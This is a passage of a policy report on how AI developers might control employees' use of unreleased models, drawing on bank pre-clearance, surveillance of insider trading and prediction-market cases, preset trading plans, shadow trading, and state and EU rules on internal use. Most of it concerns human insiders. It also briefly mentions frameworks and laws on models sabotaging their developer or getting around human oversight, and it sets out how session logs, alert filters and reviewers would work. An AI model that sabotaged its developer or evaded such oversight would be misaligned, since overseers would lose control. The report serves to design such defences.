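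The engineer with the browser test could get a separate login for the project, with access to the model's security features and a test machine with the browser installed. The permission would end on the date in her request, or earlier if a new model version replaced the one she requested. A stronger version might find much more dangerous flaws, so the control room should review the project again before she switches.

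The main loss is that nobody checks what she asks between reviews. After a month of working on the browser, she could paste in code from a bank's payment system and ask the model to find flaws in it. Her permissions could block her from the developer's other machines, but they couldn't easily limit a general-purpose model to one subject. Someone who approved each prompt would at least have a chance to notice. The review of her logs might also catch the request, but only after she had the answer.

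Approving individual prompts would not stop all misuse either. If she found ten flaws in the browser, reported nine and sold the tenth, every prompt would have matched her approved purpose. The control room could reduce this risk by having a second person on the project receive the results directly from the model.

A project approval also lasts much longer than a bank's approval of a trade, which often expires within a day because the employee's knowledge can change overnight. An engineer's circumstances can change during a quarter too. She might accept a job at a rival or start her own company. The developer could require her to report such a change and could then suspend her permissions until the control room had reviewed them, though this would depend on her honesty.

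A few acts should still need approval every time, because the developer could not undo the damage. The clearest example is copying a model's weights to another system. Another is switching off the safeguards on a model that many people use. If such requests came up five times a day and each took an hour to review, one person could handle them, and it would be practical to have a second person confirm each decision.

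## Surveillance, and the prediction-market cases at OpenAI and Google

Pre-clearance depends on employees asking for permission, and someone who means to profit from a secret won't ask. Exchanges, regulators and firms therefore also search for misuse after it has happened.

### From a well-timed trade to the person who knew

Suppose the chemicals company announces its takeover on a Monday and the target's shares jump 30%. The exchange's surveillance staff look at who bought the target's shares and call options in the weeks before. Most of the buyers are funds that trade the stock constantly. One is a dentist who had never bought options before and spent $40,000 on them the previous Thursday.

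The dentist may just have been lucky. To find out, investigators look for a connection between him and someone who knew about the deal. They ask the two companies, their banks and their lawyers for the names of everyone who worked on it, and find that the dentist is the brother-in-law of one of the bankers. The bank's records show that the banker opened the final offer on Wednesday afternoon, and phone records show that the two men spoke for 20 minutes that evening. Nobody recorded the conversation, but the sequence would be hard to explain innocently.

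The bank can also search its own records without waiting for the announcement, by comparing employees' trades in watch-list securities with their messages and the files they opened. This search would probably never have found the dentist, because he doesn't work at the bank. The regulator can see his trade but doesn't know who was working on the deal until it asks. Investigators usually need both the bank's records and the regulator's, and the records have to identify individuals, which Virtu's shared logins did not.

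The same method works on a small scale. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, investigated a user who had traded about $4,000 on markets about videos by MrBeast, who runs YouTube's biggest channel. Pollard (2026) reports in *MrBeast fired video editor* that the user's success was "near-perfect" and that he turned out to be an editor at MrBeast's company. Kalshi fined him $20,000, suspended him for two years and alerted federal regulators, and the company fired him. A company spokesperson also asked exchanges to share their findings more openly. An employer needs to know about an employee's bets before it can compare them with its own access records.

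### Betting on company secrets

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of five cents therefore implies a probability of about 5%, and someone who buys at that price knowing the event will happen makes a profit of 19 times the stake. Such contracts make some secrets much easier to trade on. News of one product's launch date might barely move the share price of a company as large as Google, but a correct bet on the date pays out in full.

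The platforms did not always object to insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the chief executive of Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, had praised his platform for giving people a financial incentive to reveal information. An insider's bet helps people who rely on the odds by making them more accurate, but it harms the people who took the other side.

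Exchanges licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and related contracts, have a duty to discipline their own users. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, none had publicly done so for manipulation involving an event contract until February 25, 2026, when Kalshi announced the case of the video editor and one other. The announcements prompted the CFTC to issue an advisory, which is weaker than a new rule, emphasizing the importance of compliance for both exchanges and traders.

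It is less clear how much the advisory affects Polymarket's main platform, which is based in Panama and officially closed to Americans. Both cases at technology companies involve Polymarket.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the employee used confidential company information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

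Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that shows each account's wallet address but not its owner's name. Unusual Whales searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI since March 2023, based on account age, trading history and bet size. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets. Many concerned the launch dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

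The most suspicious cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never placed another bet. The Information found a similar pattern in December 2025. Four accounts made over $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, and the company released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

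These are reasons for suspicion, but nobody has publicly connected any of the 77 positions to the employee OpenAI fired. Thirteen wallets could belong to one insider, to 13 friends of an insider, or to strangers who saw the same rumor. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, used a similar method across Polymarket and identified 556 wallets that had opened, won a long-shot bet and often then disappeared. But its co-founder David Szakonyi warned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026).

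The nonprofit's figures also show how selection can exaggerate such results. Of the 556 wallets, 152 were especially successful on military and defense markets and won 97.2% of the time, but the study chose wallets partly because they had won. A better test would select wallets by their age and the size of their first bet, without looking at the results, and then count how many won.

### The charges against a Google engineer

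Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian security engineer living in Switzerland, had worked at Google since 2014. On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over bets that made about $1.2 million on Polymarket. Google put him on leave. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York cautions in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that the complaint contains only allegations.

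The bets concerned Year in Search, Google's annual list of top trending searches. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the confidential 2025 data on about October 15 and began betting the next day. On November 27, he allegedly looked again, learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, and about three hours later bet on d4vd at odds close to zero. By the time Google published the list on December 4, he had allegedly risked about $2.75 million on at least 23 contracts, and nearly all his predictions were right.

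Prosecutors are using the same sort of evidence as in the dentist's case: a record of access followed shortly by a bet. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) describes amateurs on the chat service Discord who search prediction markets for large, unusual bets to copy. They had noticed the account, named "AlphaRaccoon", before Google published its list. After people online speculated that the account belonged to a Google insider, Spagnuolo allegedly deleted the username, though he could not delete the trades.

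The CFTC acknowledges in its complaint that this speculation informed the government's investigation, according to Morrison Foerster. Polymarket says it also flagged the trader, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The FBI later traced the account's cryptocurrency payments, although prosecutors allege the trader had sent money through a service designed to hide wallet addresses.

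It is unclear how many people at Google could have seen the data. A Google spokesperson said that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees", but the complaint says Google restricted access to "only a limited number of employees", according to Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*. Perhaps everyone could open the tool, but only some people could see the search data in it. If the spokesperson's description is right, a list of people with permission would have named the whole company, so investigators would have needed to know who had looked at the data and when.

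Google's warnings apparently did little to deter Spagnuolo. Prosecutors say that the tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner and that he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies.

Whether he broke US law is still undecided. On September 2, 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, with three arguments that Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports from Wired:

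- The bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates.
- The United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who bets on a foreign platform.
- The information had no commercial value to Google.

They did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information.

The argument about commercial value relies on a recent appeal. A former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, bought items shortly before the company promoted them on its homepage. In July 2025, an appeals court overturned his wire fraud conviction because the jury had not been told that confidential business information counts as property only if it has value of its own to the business. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) suggests that prosecutors wrote the Google complaint with this ruling in mind, because the complaint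 dwells on what Year in Search is worth to Google's advertising business. Google's spokesperson called the data "our marketing material", which may help the defense.

The commodities fraud charge does not require the information to be property, but it does require the bets to be swaps. Sidley considers this harder to prove here than in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, which could have affected oil prices. Search rankings, by contrast, mostly affect Google's own revenue. On October 26, 2026, the same court refused to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke and left the question of whether his bets were swaps for trial, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The ruling is a bad sign for Spagnuolo, but it doesn't decide his motion.

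The CFTC (2026) has also sued him. It wants him to give up the profits, pay restitution and penalties, and be banned from trading.

### Logging the use of a model

Both cases concern information about a company. The OpenAI employee may have known a launch date, and Spagnuolo allegedly knew a list of names. Neither is accused of using an unreleased model for private gain, so the cases provide evidence about a developer's informed group but little about the people who use its unreleased models.

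To find misuse by users, the developer would have to log what they do with the model, as several published proposals recommend. A useful log entry would contain:

- the user's name, the time and the model version
- the approved project, if there is one
- the text of the request and the answer
- any files the model opened, code it ran or messages it sent
- whether its safeguards were on

Software would scan the entries and send suspicious ones to the control room. The developer would also have to stop engineers from editing the log. Every day, it could send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the full text. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. The auditor could detect tampering this way without reading any of the sessions, but the fingerprint would not help detect use that was never logged.

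Even with a complete log, the developer would often lack the suspicious trade that tells investigators where to look.

If Spagnuolo had looked up the search data and never bet on it, the log would have shown an employee opening marketing data with a tool that Google says everyone could use. Nobody would have had a reason to ask him about it. The lookups became suspicious only because AlphaRaccoon made such good bets.

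An engineer could ask an unreleased model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, then sell the flaw to a criminal gang. If the gang paid her privately, no exchange would record the sale. If it attacked the hospital six months later, the hospital's investigators would see that someone had found the flaw, but not that an AI model had found it or which company's model it was. An engineer who used the model to design a rival product might leave no visible sign until the product appeared, perhaps years later. If executives used a model to plan a seizure of power, the first outside evidence might come too late to stop them.

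Some misuse would still leave a trace outside the company, such as a bet on a launch date or a sudden run of bug bounties. Developers should look for these traces because they are easy to check. To find other misuse, reviewers would have to start from the log and pick it out from ordinary work.

### A thousand false alerts a day

Abuse would probably be a tiny fraction of what a log contains, so even an accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose staff and their autonomous agents run a million sessions a day, where a session is one conversation or one task, and one session in ten million is abusive. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and a filter that good might be hard to build.

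There would be one abusive session every ten days, and the filter would catch nine out of ten of them, or about one every 11 days. It would also flag 0.1% of the million harmless sessions each day, so the control room would receive 1,000 false alerts a day, or about 11,000 for every true one.

The ratio depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change to the assumptions | False alerts a day | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
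|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | One every 11 days | 1 in 11,000 |
| The filter catches all abuse | 1,000 | One every 10 days | 1 in 10,000 |
| Abuse is ten times as common | 1,000 | Nearly one a day | 1 in 1,100 |
| The filter makes a tenth as many false alarms | 100 | One every 11 days | 1 in 1,100 |
| The filter makes a hundredth as many false alarms | 10 | One every 11 days | 1 in 110 |

Catching the last 10% of abuse would barely change the reviewers' work. A filter that wrongly flagged fewer harmless sessions would help them far more.

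If each alert took ten minutes to review, the developer would need 21 full-time reviewers. Each would close about 48 alerts a day and see a real one roughly once a year. After months of harmless alerts, most people would start closing them without much thought. Morgan Stanley's staff dismissed a genuine warning about block trades as "not possible", even though they had much better reason to expect wrongdoing than these reviewers would.

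The developer could keep reviewers alert by planting fake abusive sessions in the log. This would also measure how much abuse the filter and the reviewers catch. The developer couldn't learn that from real cases, because there would be only about 37 a year and it would never hear about most of the ones it missed. But planted sessions don't show how common real abuse is, so the rate of one in ten million would still be a guess.

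### Roles and repeated alerts

A second filter that read the same text would be of limited help. A security engineer who is testing a web browser with permission writes much the same requests as one who plans to sell any flaws they find. Both filters would probably flag both engineers, so reviewers need information that isn't in the text to tell them apart.

Suppose the user's role and approved projects explain 99% of the false alerts, leaving ten a day. Some abusers will have a suitable project as cover, so suppose only 80% of the true alerts remain. About one alert in 140 would then be true. Three people could share the alerts and spend two hours on each, long enough to read the earlier sessions and call the employee.

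However, a fifth of the abuse the filter had caught would now escape because it matched the employee's job. Employees whose jobs best disguise abuse, such as testers who use a helpful-only model, would also tend to have the most dangerous access. The control room should therefore examine a random sample of testers' sessions, even when their projects explain all the activity.

Patterns across sessions provide more evidence. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 5,300 employees, investigates anyone who has three unexplained alerts in a month. If false alerts fell on staff at random, only about two innocent people a year would be investigated. In practice, the alerts would cluster. An engineer whose new project was missing from the records might set off ten alerts in a week, but the control room could fix the problem with a single update to the records.

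Reviewing sessions together can also reveal abuse that no single session would. An employee who wants help with malware might ask for one harmless-looking piece on Monday and another on Thursday, or spread the requests over two colleagues' logins. A filter that checks each session separately would classify every request as ordinary programming.

None of this would catch someone who needs only one session. Waiting for a second alert would make no sense for an act that the developer can't undo, such as copying a model's weights.

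### The cost to staff privacy

At 1,000 false alerts a day, reviewers would read an innocent session from the average employee every five or six days. At ten a day, they would read one about every year and a half. A more accurate system is therefore less intrusive in one respect, but it requires the control room to keep a detailed file on everyone's projects, permissions and past alerts.

Bank employees already accept that their firms read their emails and brokerage statements. But people often ask an AI model about things they would never put in a work email, such as a medical test, a dispute with a manager or an offer from a competitor. The developer could reduce the problem by giving staff a separate account on its public product for personal questions and leaving that account out of the review. Staff would not have the newest model for these questions, but few of them would need it.

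Worse, executives could use the logs to find their critics. An employee might ask the model to help write a complaint to a regulator or to check whether a company policy is legal. If the chief executive could search the log for such requests, surveillance would help silence the people most likely to report a serious abuse. Such a log would be especially useful to the kind of leader that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

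The control room could give reviewers a code instead of each employee's name and reveal the name only when two reviewers agree that an alert deserves investigation. Executives should not have access to the text of other people's sessions. Every search of the log should create an entry that the outside auditor could read.

The developer must also decide how long to keep the text. Deleting it after a month would protect staff but destroy the evidence if a flaw found in January led to an attack in July. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the text of most unflagged sessions after a year and keep only the user, date, model version and project for longer. Investigators could still learn who had been working on the hospital's software, though not what they had asked. For helpful-only models, which few people use and which could do the most harm, the developer should probably keep everything.

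## Anthropic's preset trading plans and the law on shadow trading

A preset trading plan commits a person to trades before she has a secret to act on, whereas surveillance finds people who have already acted on one. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, an employee who has no material nonpublic information (MNPI) writes down how many shares she will sell, when and at what price. A broker later makes the sales regardless of what she has learned since. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and reportedly will soon require most of its staff to sell this way.

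### Deciding before knowing

Executives often own a lot of their company's stock and regularly know things about it that investors don't. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) quotes the SEC's reasons for writing the rule. The agency doubted that anyone who knows a secret can ignore it when deciding whether to trade, and it cited an appeals court's remark that "material information cannot lay idle in the human brain". But it recognized that someone might decide in March to sell in May and learn the secret only in April. The rule gives that person a defense if she can prove she decided before she learned it.

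One example is a plan that Greg Meland, the chairman of Datalink, adopted in February 2006. His broker could sell up to 120,000 of his shares over a year, and no more than 30,000 a month. The sales had to be made in the first ten business days of the month, at $3 or more per share. Meland had nothing left to decide, and anyone with the broker's records could check the sales against the plan.

The rule had a large loophole, because an executive could cancel a plan at any time, even after learning a secret. Suppose the finance chief of an AI developer schedules a sale for the week before a model launch, without knowing how good the model will be. She can let the sale go ahead before investors find out if the model turns out badly, or cancel it and sell at a higher price after the launch if the model turns out well. Insider-trading law covers buying and selling, so it doesn't cover the cancellation.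 Jagolinzer's earlier research suggested that some executives did this, since companies' shares tended to do well after insiders ended their plans early.

### What 20,595 plans revealed

Larcker and colleagues examined 20,595 plans, which 10,123 executives had used to sell $105.3 billion of stock between January 2016 and May 2020. Nearly all the forms that recorded when the plans began were on paper, and the SEC destroyed them after 90 days. The researchers had to buy the data from a company that scanned the forms.

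The study measured how long each executive waited between adopting the plan and making the first sale. It then compared the company's shares with others in its industry over the six months after the sale. If the shares did worse, the executive had avoided a loss by selling.

| Type of plan | Shares' performance against their industry after the sale |
|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adopting the plan | −2.5% |
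| First sale after 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| First sale after more than 60 days | No evidence of avoided losses |
| First sale before that quarter's earnings announcement | −2% to −3% |
| Only one sale, after a short wait | −4% |

About 39% of plans led to a sale within 60 days, and 49% covered only one sale. The typical gain was fairly small. For plans with a wait of less than 30 days, it was about $14,000, or 2.5% of the median sale of $573,000. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish whether any particular executive used inside information.

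The results are good evidence for a waiting period, since many secrets become public within two months. But executives whose plans had only one sale avoided losses no matter how long they waited before selling. Some executives may be able to foresee bad news more than two months ahead, and a waiting period would not stop them from trading on it.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, drew on this research when he criticized the rule in June 2021, according to Law360's *SEC's Eye on Exec Trading Plans Should Keep Issuers Wary* (2021). The SEC changed the rule in 2022 to require, among other things, a wait before the first trade and a good-faith certification from executives that they have no MNPI when they set up a plan, according to AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*. The duty of good faith now also covers how people use their plans, which makes a well-timed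 cancellation riskier but does not forbid it.

The minimum wait for ordinary employees is 30 days, and directors and officers must wait longer. In the study, executives who waited 30 to 60 days still avoided losses. Ordinary employees usually know less than executives, so 30 days may be enough at most companies. It is less likely to be enough at an AI developer, where a junior engineer may know how good the next model is.

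### Anthropic's rules for its staff

In July 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering preset plans for all its employees and might not yet have decided. Business Insider described the policy in more detail just before the listing. Its account relied on Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees at the wealth manager Aspiriant. As Mint summarizes it, the policy has three stages:

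1. On the first day of trading, employees could sell 10% of their shares.
2. After Anthropic's first quarterly results, early in 2027, they can sell another 35%.
3. From then on, they must use preset plans, which they can set up only during a five-day window around each quarter's results. Many of them must wait 60 days before the first sale.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the first stage. It allowed staff, former staff and directors other than the founders to sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year. The account of the preset plans relies on the press reports and Greenip, so the details may be wrong or change.

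Companies have generally reserved preset trading plans for senior managers, according to Greenip. Most large technology companies rely on blackout periods for ordinary staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

According to Greenip, the main benefit is that managers can discuss sensitive information more openly. Suppose a company with ordinary trading windows signs a huge contract while trading is open. If managers tell the whole staff, they have to stop everyone from selling until the news is public, so they may prefer to tell almost nobody. If employees had instead scheduled their sales months earlier, managers could tell them about the contract without affecting those sales. This would be especially useful at an AI developer, where secrecy between teams slows research.

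The 60-day wait also fits the pace of model releases better than the 30-day legal minimum. Suppose a listed developer follows Mythos Preview's timetable, from internal release on February 24 to announcement on April 7, with a model that will disappoint investors. An employee who improperly adopts a plan on the first day could sell from March 26 under a 30-day wait, before the announcement. Under a 60-day wait, he could not sell until April 25, after the announcement, so he would gain nothing from breaking the rule. However, 60 days would be too short for a model that stayed internal for six months, as GPT-4 did.

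A more serious difficulty is that employees can adopt a plan only when they have no MNPI. Some of Anthropic's engineers may be using an unreleased model in every quarterly window. If the model matters enough to investors to count as MNPI, those engineers can't validly adopt a plan until it becomes public. Greater openness would extend this problem to every employee who heard about the model. Investors expect regular upgrades, so many new models may not be material. But a jump in ability like Mythos Preview's probably would be, and the company might have to postpone the window for nearly everyone.

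The policy also inconveniences staff. An employee who misses a window by a day must wait about three months for the next one and then up to 60 more days, so she could need five months to turn shares into cash. Anthropic's employees did have a chance to sell some shares before the policy began.

When they go public, other AI companies could copy this system with few changes for sales of their own shares. But an employee whose sales of Anthropic shares are all fixed in advance can still bet on a launch date or trade another company's shares.

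### The Panuwat case

Shadow trading means using MNPI about one company to trade the securities of another, economically linked company. Gesmer Updegrove recounts that Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was going to buy Medivation and then bought options in Incyte, another drug company. He did not trade Medivation's shares, but he expected the acquisition to raise the value of similar companies, and it did.

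The SEC sued him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. The judge upheld the verdict that September and imposed the maximum civil penalty of $321,197.40, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC's Victory in "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024). *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) puts the penalty at three times his profits, which means he made about $107,000.

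The SEC had to convince the jury that news about Medivation was material to Incyte's investors. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading* quotes the judge's reasoning that the companies were connected because both were in a "niche section of the biopharmaceutical market".

The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade in Incyte. Medivation's policy banned employees from using its secrets to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company", including Medivation's significant competitors, customers, suppliers and partners. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and did not cover Incyte, because the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. The judge held that the word "including" meant the list only gave examples. He also found evidence of broader duties, such as not using Medivation's confidential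 information for personal benefit, according to Freshfields.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and three judges heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the text clearly favored Panuwat, while Judge Nguyen was more skeptical of Panuwat's arguments and suggested that the policy's drafters had made it broad on purpose. Akin thought Panuwat could at most hope for a new trial. The court had not ruled by mid-August, judging by the news list in Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

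If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory. Akin's *The SEC Wins 'Shadow Insider Trading' Trial* notes that the SEC has always maintained that the theory is not new and that this was an ordinary misappropriation case. That position has some merit, since O'Hagan also used his firm's secret to trade another company's shares. But O'Hagan's secret was about a bid for Pillsbury, the company whose shares he traded, while Panuwat's secret was connected to Incyte only because investors might compare Incyte with his employer.

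### An engineer who expects a model to hurt another company

Leila tests an unreleased model at an AI developer and finds that it prepares company tax returns as well as the best software on the market. A listed company makes nearly all its money from that software. A week before the model's launch, she buys put options (contracts that gain value when a share price falls) on the software company's stock. The shares drop 20% after the launch.

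Her best defense would depend on how the developer had written its trading policy:

| Policy bans using the developer's secrets to trade | Does it cover Leila? |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's own shares | No. The SEC would need to rely on a general duty to her employer. |
| Shares of competitors, customers and suppliers | Perhaps. The developer may not compete with the software company until the launch. |
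| Shares of any company | Yes, if the secret is material to that company's investors. |

The law is least settled for the first row. Leila's employer trusted her with the information for her work, and the SEC could argue that this alone created a duty not to profit from it. Judge VanDyke asked whether a written policy would override such a duty, and the SEC's lawyer replied that the court did not have to decide. If a written policy does override it, a narrow policy could allow employees to make trades that would otherwise be illegal.

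A survey by the law firm White & Case found that only 20% of companies specifically banned shadow trading, up two percentage points from its 2024 survey, according to Securities Docket's *Is Shadow Trading Prohibited in Your Company's Insider Trading Policy?*. Most policies cover trades in customers, suppliers and partners, but only when the employee has learned something about those companies. Leila has learned something about her own employer's product, so such a policy might not cover her even if the tax company were a customer.

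It is also unclear how strong the connection between the two companies must be. Leila's case is fairly easy because the tax company depends on one product and the model replaces it. Now suppose she knows only that the model is much better at programming than anything on sale. This could hurt hundreds of software companies and help the makers of the chips that run the model. At some point the effect on any one company becomes too uncertain to be material, and Panuwat's case, with one deal and a small group of drug companies, gives little idea where. (Asking the model itself to pick stocks from public data would raise different legal questions.)

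Even under a broad reading of the law, the developer could probably still buy the put options itself, since it would be using its own confidential information.

A developer can settle much of the legal uncertainty about its staff by banning them from using its secrets to trade any company's securities. Employees would still have to judge which companies a model might affect, and they would often get this wrong. A restricted list of those companies would help, but like a bank's list, it could reveal the secret.

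A simpler rule would let employees with early access buy only broad funds, or require them to trade individual shares through preset plans with the same 60-day wait. Leila could then still own shares in a tax company, but she could not bet against one the week before a launch. Such a rule would intrude heavily on employees' private finances. That seems reasonable for people who test unreleased models, but harder to justify for a cafeteria cook.

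### Declaring a purpose before access

Committing in advance works well for share sales because a few numbers fully specify a sale. The employee can choose those numbers without inside information, and any departure from them is easy to see.

The nearest equivalent for using a model is to declare a purpose and a budget before getting access to it. Suppose four engineers will receive a new model on Monday. The Friday before, they tell the control room in writing that they will use up to 2,000 hours of model time over three months to speed up the company's training code. If one of them starts using the model in the third week to design a product for her own future company, she can't claim that this was part of the project all along.

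The developer could also check the dates of these statements for warning signs. Larcker and colleagues were suspicious of plans adopted after a quarter ended but before the company published its earnings, when executives probably knew the results. Likewise, the control room should look harder at a request for access that arrives the day after the first test results circulate inside the company. The person asking may have a good reason, but she chose her purpose after learning what the model can do.

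A declared purpose restricts people much less than a trading plan does, because research changes direction. The four engineers might find that the model is poor at improving training code but excellent at finding security flaws. The developer would want them to pursue the security work, and a rule that held them to their original purpose would waste much of the model's value.

Rule 10b5-1 lets a person modify a plan only while she has no MNPI. People who use an unreleased model can't meet an equivalent condition, since they want to change their purpose because of what they have learned from the model. The developer would have to rely on someone else's judgment instead, for example by having an independent approver review each change before the team goes ahead. A 60-day wait would be impractical because the model might be public or obsolete by then.

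Teams would also learn to write vague statements, such as "improving our research", that cover almost anything and never need changing. The control room could reject these, but if it demanded too much detail, it would have to review changes constantly.

The budget is harder to stretch than the purpose, because if the engineers use 6,000 hours instead of 2,000, the control room can see that without interpreting what they were doing. But nobody would notice an engineer who spends ten hours looking for software flaws to sell, because that would use only 0.5% of the budget.

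Budgets would therefore guard better against large abuses than small ones. A secret AI workforce of the kind Davidson and his co-authors fear would take a huge amount of computing time, but executives could hide it if they controlled both the budgets and the records. To prevent this, the developer would need to give its planned totals to an outside auditor before the model's first day of internal use, and the auditor would need its own way to measure what the company's computers ran.

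## Existing rules and proposals for internal use of unreleased models

California, New York and the European Union already impose some legal duties on how AI developers use their own models internally, and researchers have proposed stricter controls. Most of these rules and proposals focus on catastrophes, such as a model escaping its developer's control, with little coverage of employees who might use the models for personal profit.

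### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. As Kwon and Casper describe them, both laws require large developers to do four things:

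- publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
- review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
- send regulators a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents, and state whether they involved internal use

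California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. California has no register, but it protects some whistleblowers and requires developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. The protection covers employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who saw an executive misusing a model might not qualify.

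Neither law defines "extensively" or gives guidance on how to measure it. A developer could let 50 engineers use a model for a month and argue that they were still testing it. Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on the results.

Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. Suppose a developer sends its summary on December 31, gives staff a new model on January 10 and announces it publicly on February 21. The next summary is due at the end of March, more than five weeks after the announcement. A model can change a lot between reports as engineers train it further and connect it to more of the company's systems. The developer decides which of these changes are big enough to disclose.

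Regulators have no independent way to check the summary when it arrives. The laws do not require developers to include test results or incident logs. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they use internally.

The state laws are also weaker than Section 15(g), under which the SEC can charge a firm for having poor policies. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to describe its precautions and follow them, but set no minimum standard. A developer could therefore comply while promising very little. Because the duties concern catastrophic risk, they would not cover an engineer who used an unreleased model to pick stocks or start a rival business.

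### The European rules

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A code of practice published that July explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the act.

It is unclear whether the act covers a model that only its developer uses. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places one on the market, which sounds like a sale or release. However, Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, under which a model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the developer's own use. Since most internal models are connected to tools and company data, they would probably count. An exemption for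 scientific research is narrow and should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial work. Delaney and colleagues say only that the European rules arguably address internal use.

The code is more explicit about insiders than the state laws are. Signatories must "protect against insider threats", including sabotage by the models themselves. They must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and what security they have. They must also update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to new tools, although each developer judges whether a change is material.

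Kwon and Casper warn that the detailed reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, they expect the AI Office to see mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which many internal models would count as placed on the market and so should need detailed reports too. The boundaries were untested when they wrote in January 2026.

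A US federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company, so the penalty would have little effect on a developer that never released its model. The department would also need to know which companies to ask for these materials.

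Kwon and Casper suggest that the duties could begin once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model internally. This threshold would be harder to evade than a word like "extensively", but they concede that computing power may not track risk closely.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos Preview's permissions and the company's 24-hour review of the model give outsiders some idea of what the model could reach and what the company tested first. A bank examiner would also ask how many employees could use the helpful-only version, who approved their access and who read the logs.

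The large developers' safety frameworks seem to focus more on models than on staff. Delaney and colleagues cite one passage from each of three companies as evidence that the companies recognize the risks of internal use. Anthropic's passage concerns AI systems that sabotage the company from within, and Google DeepMind's concerns internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Only OpenAI's mentions malicious insiders, calling for safeguards that withstand both them and malicious outsiders.

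Delaney and colleagues say their recommendations go beyond industry practice, particularly on insider threats, where they see a gap in safety. Companies may well have stricter rules than they publish, since describing their defenses publicly would help people get around them. This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company has good controls or none.

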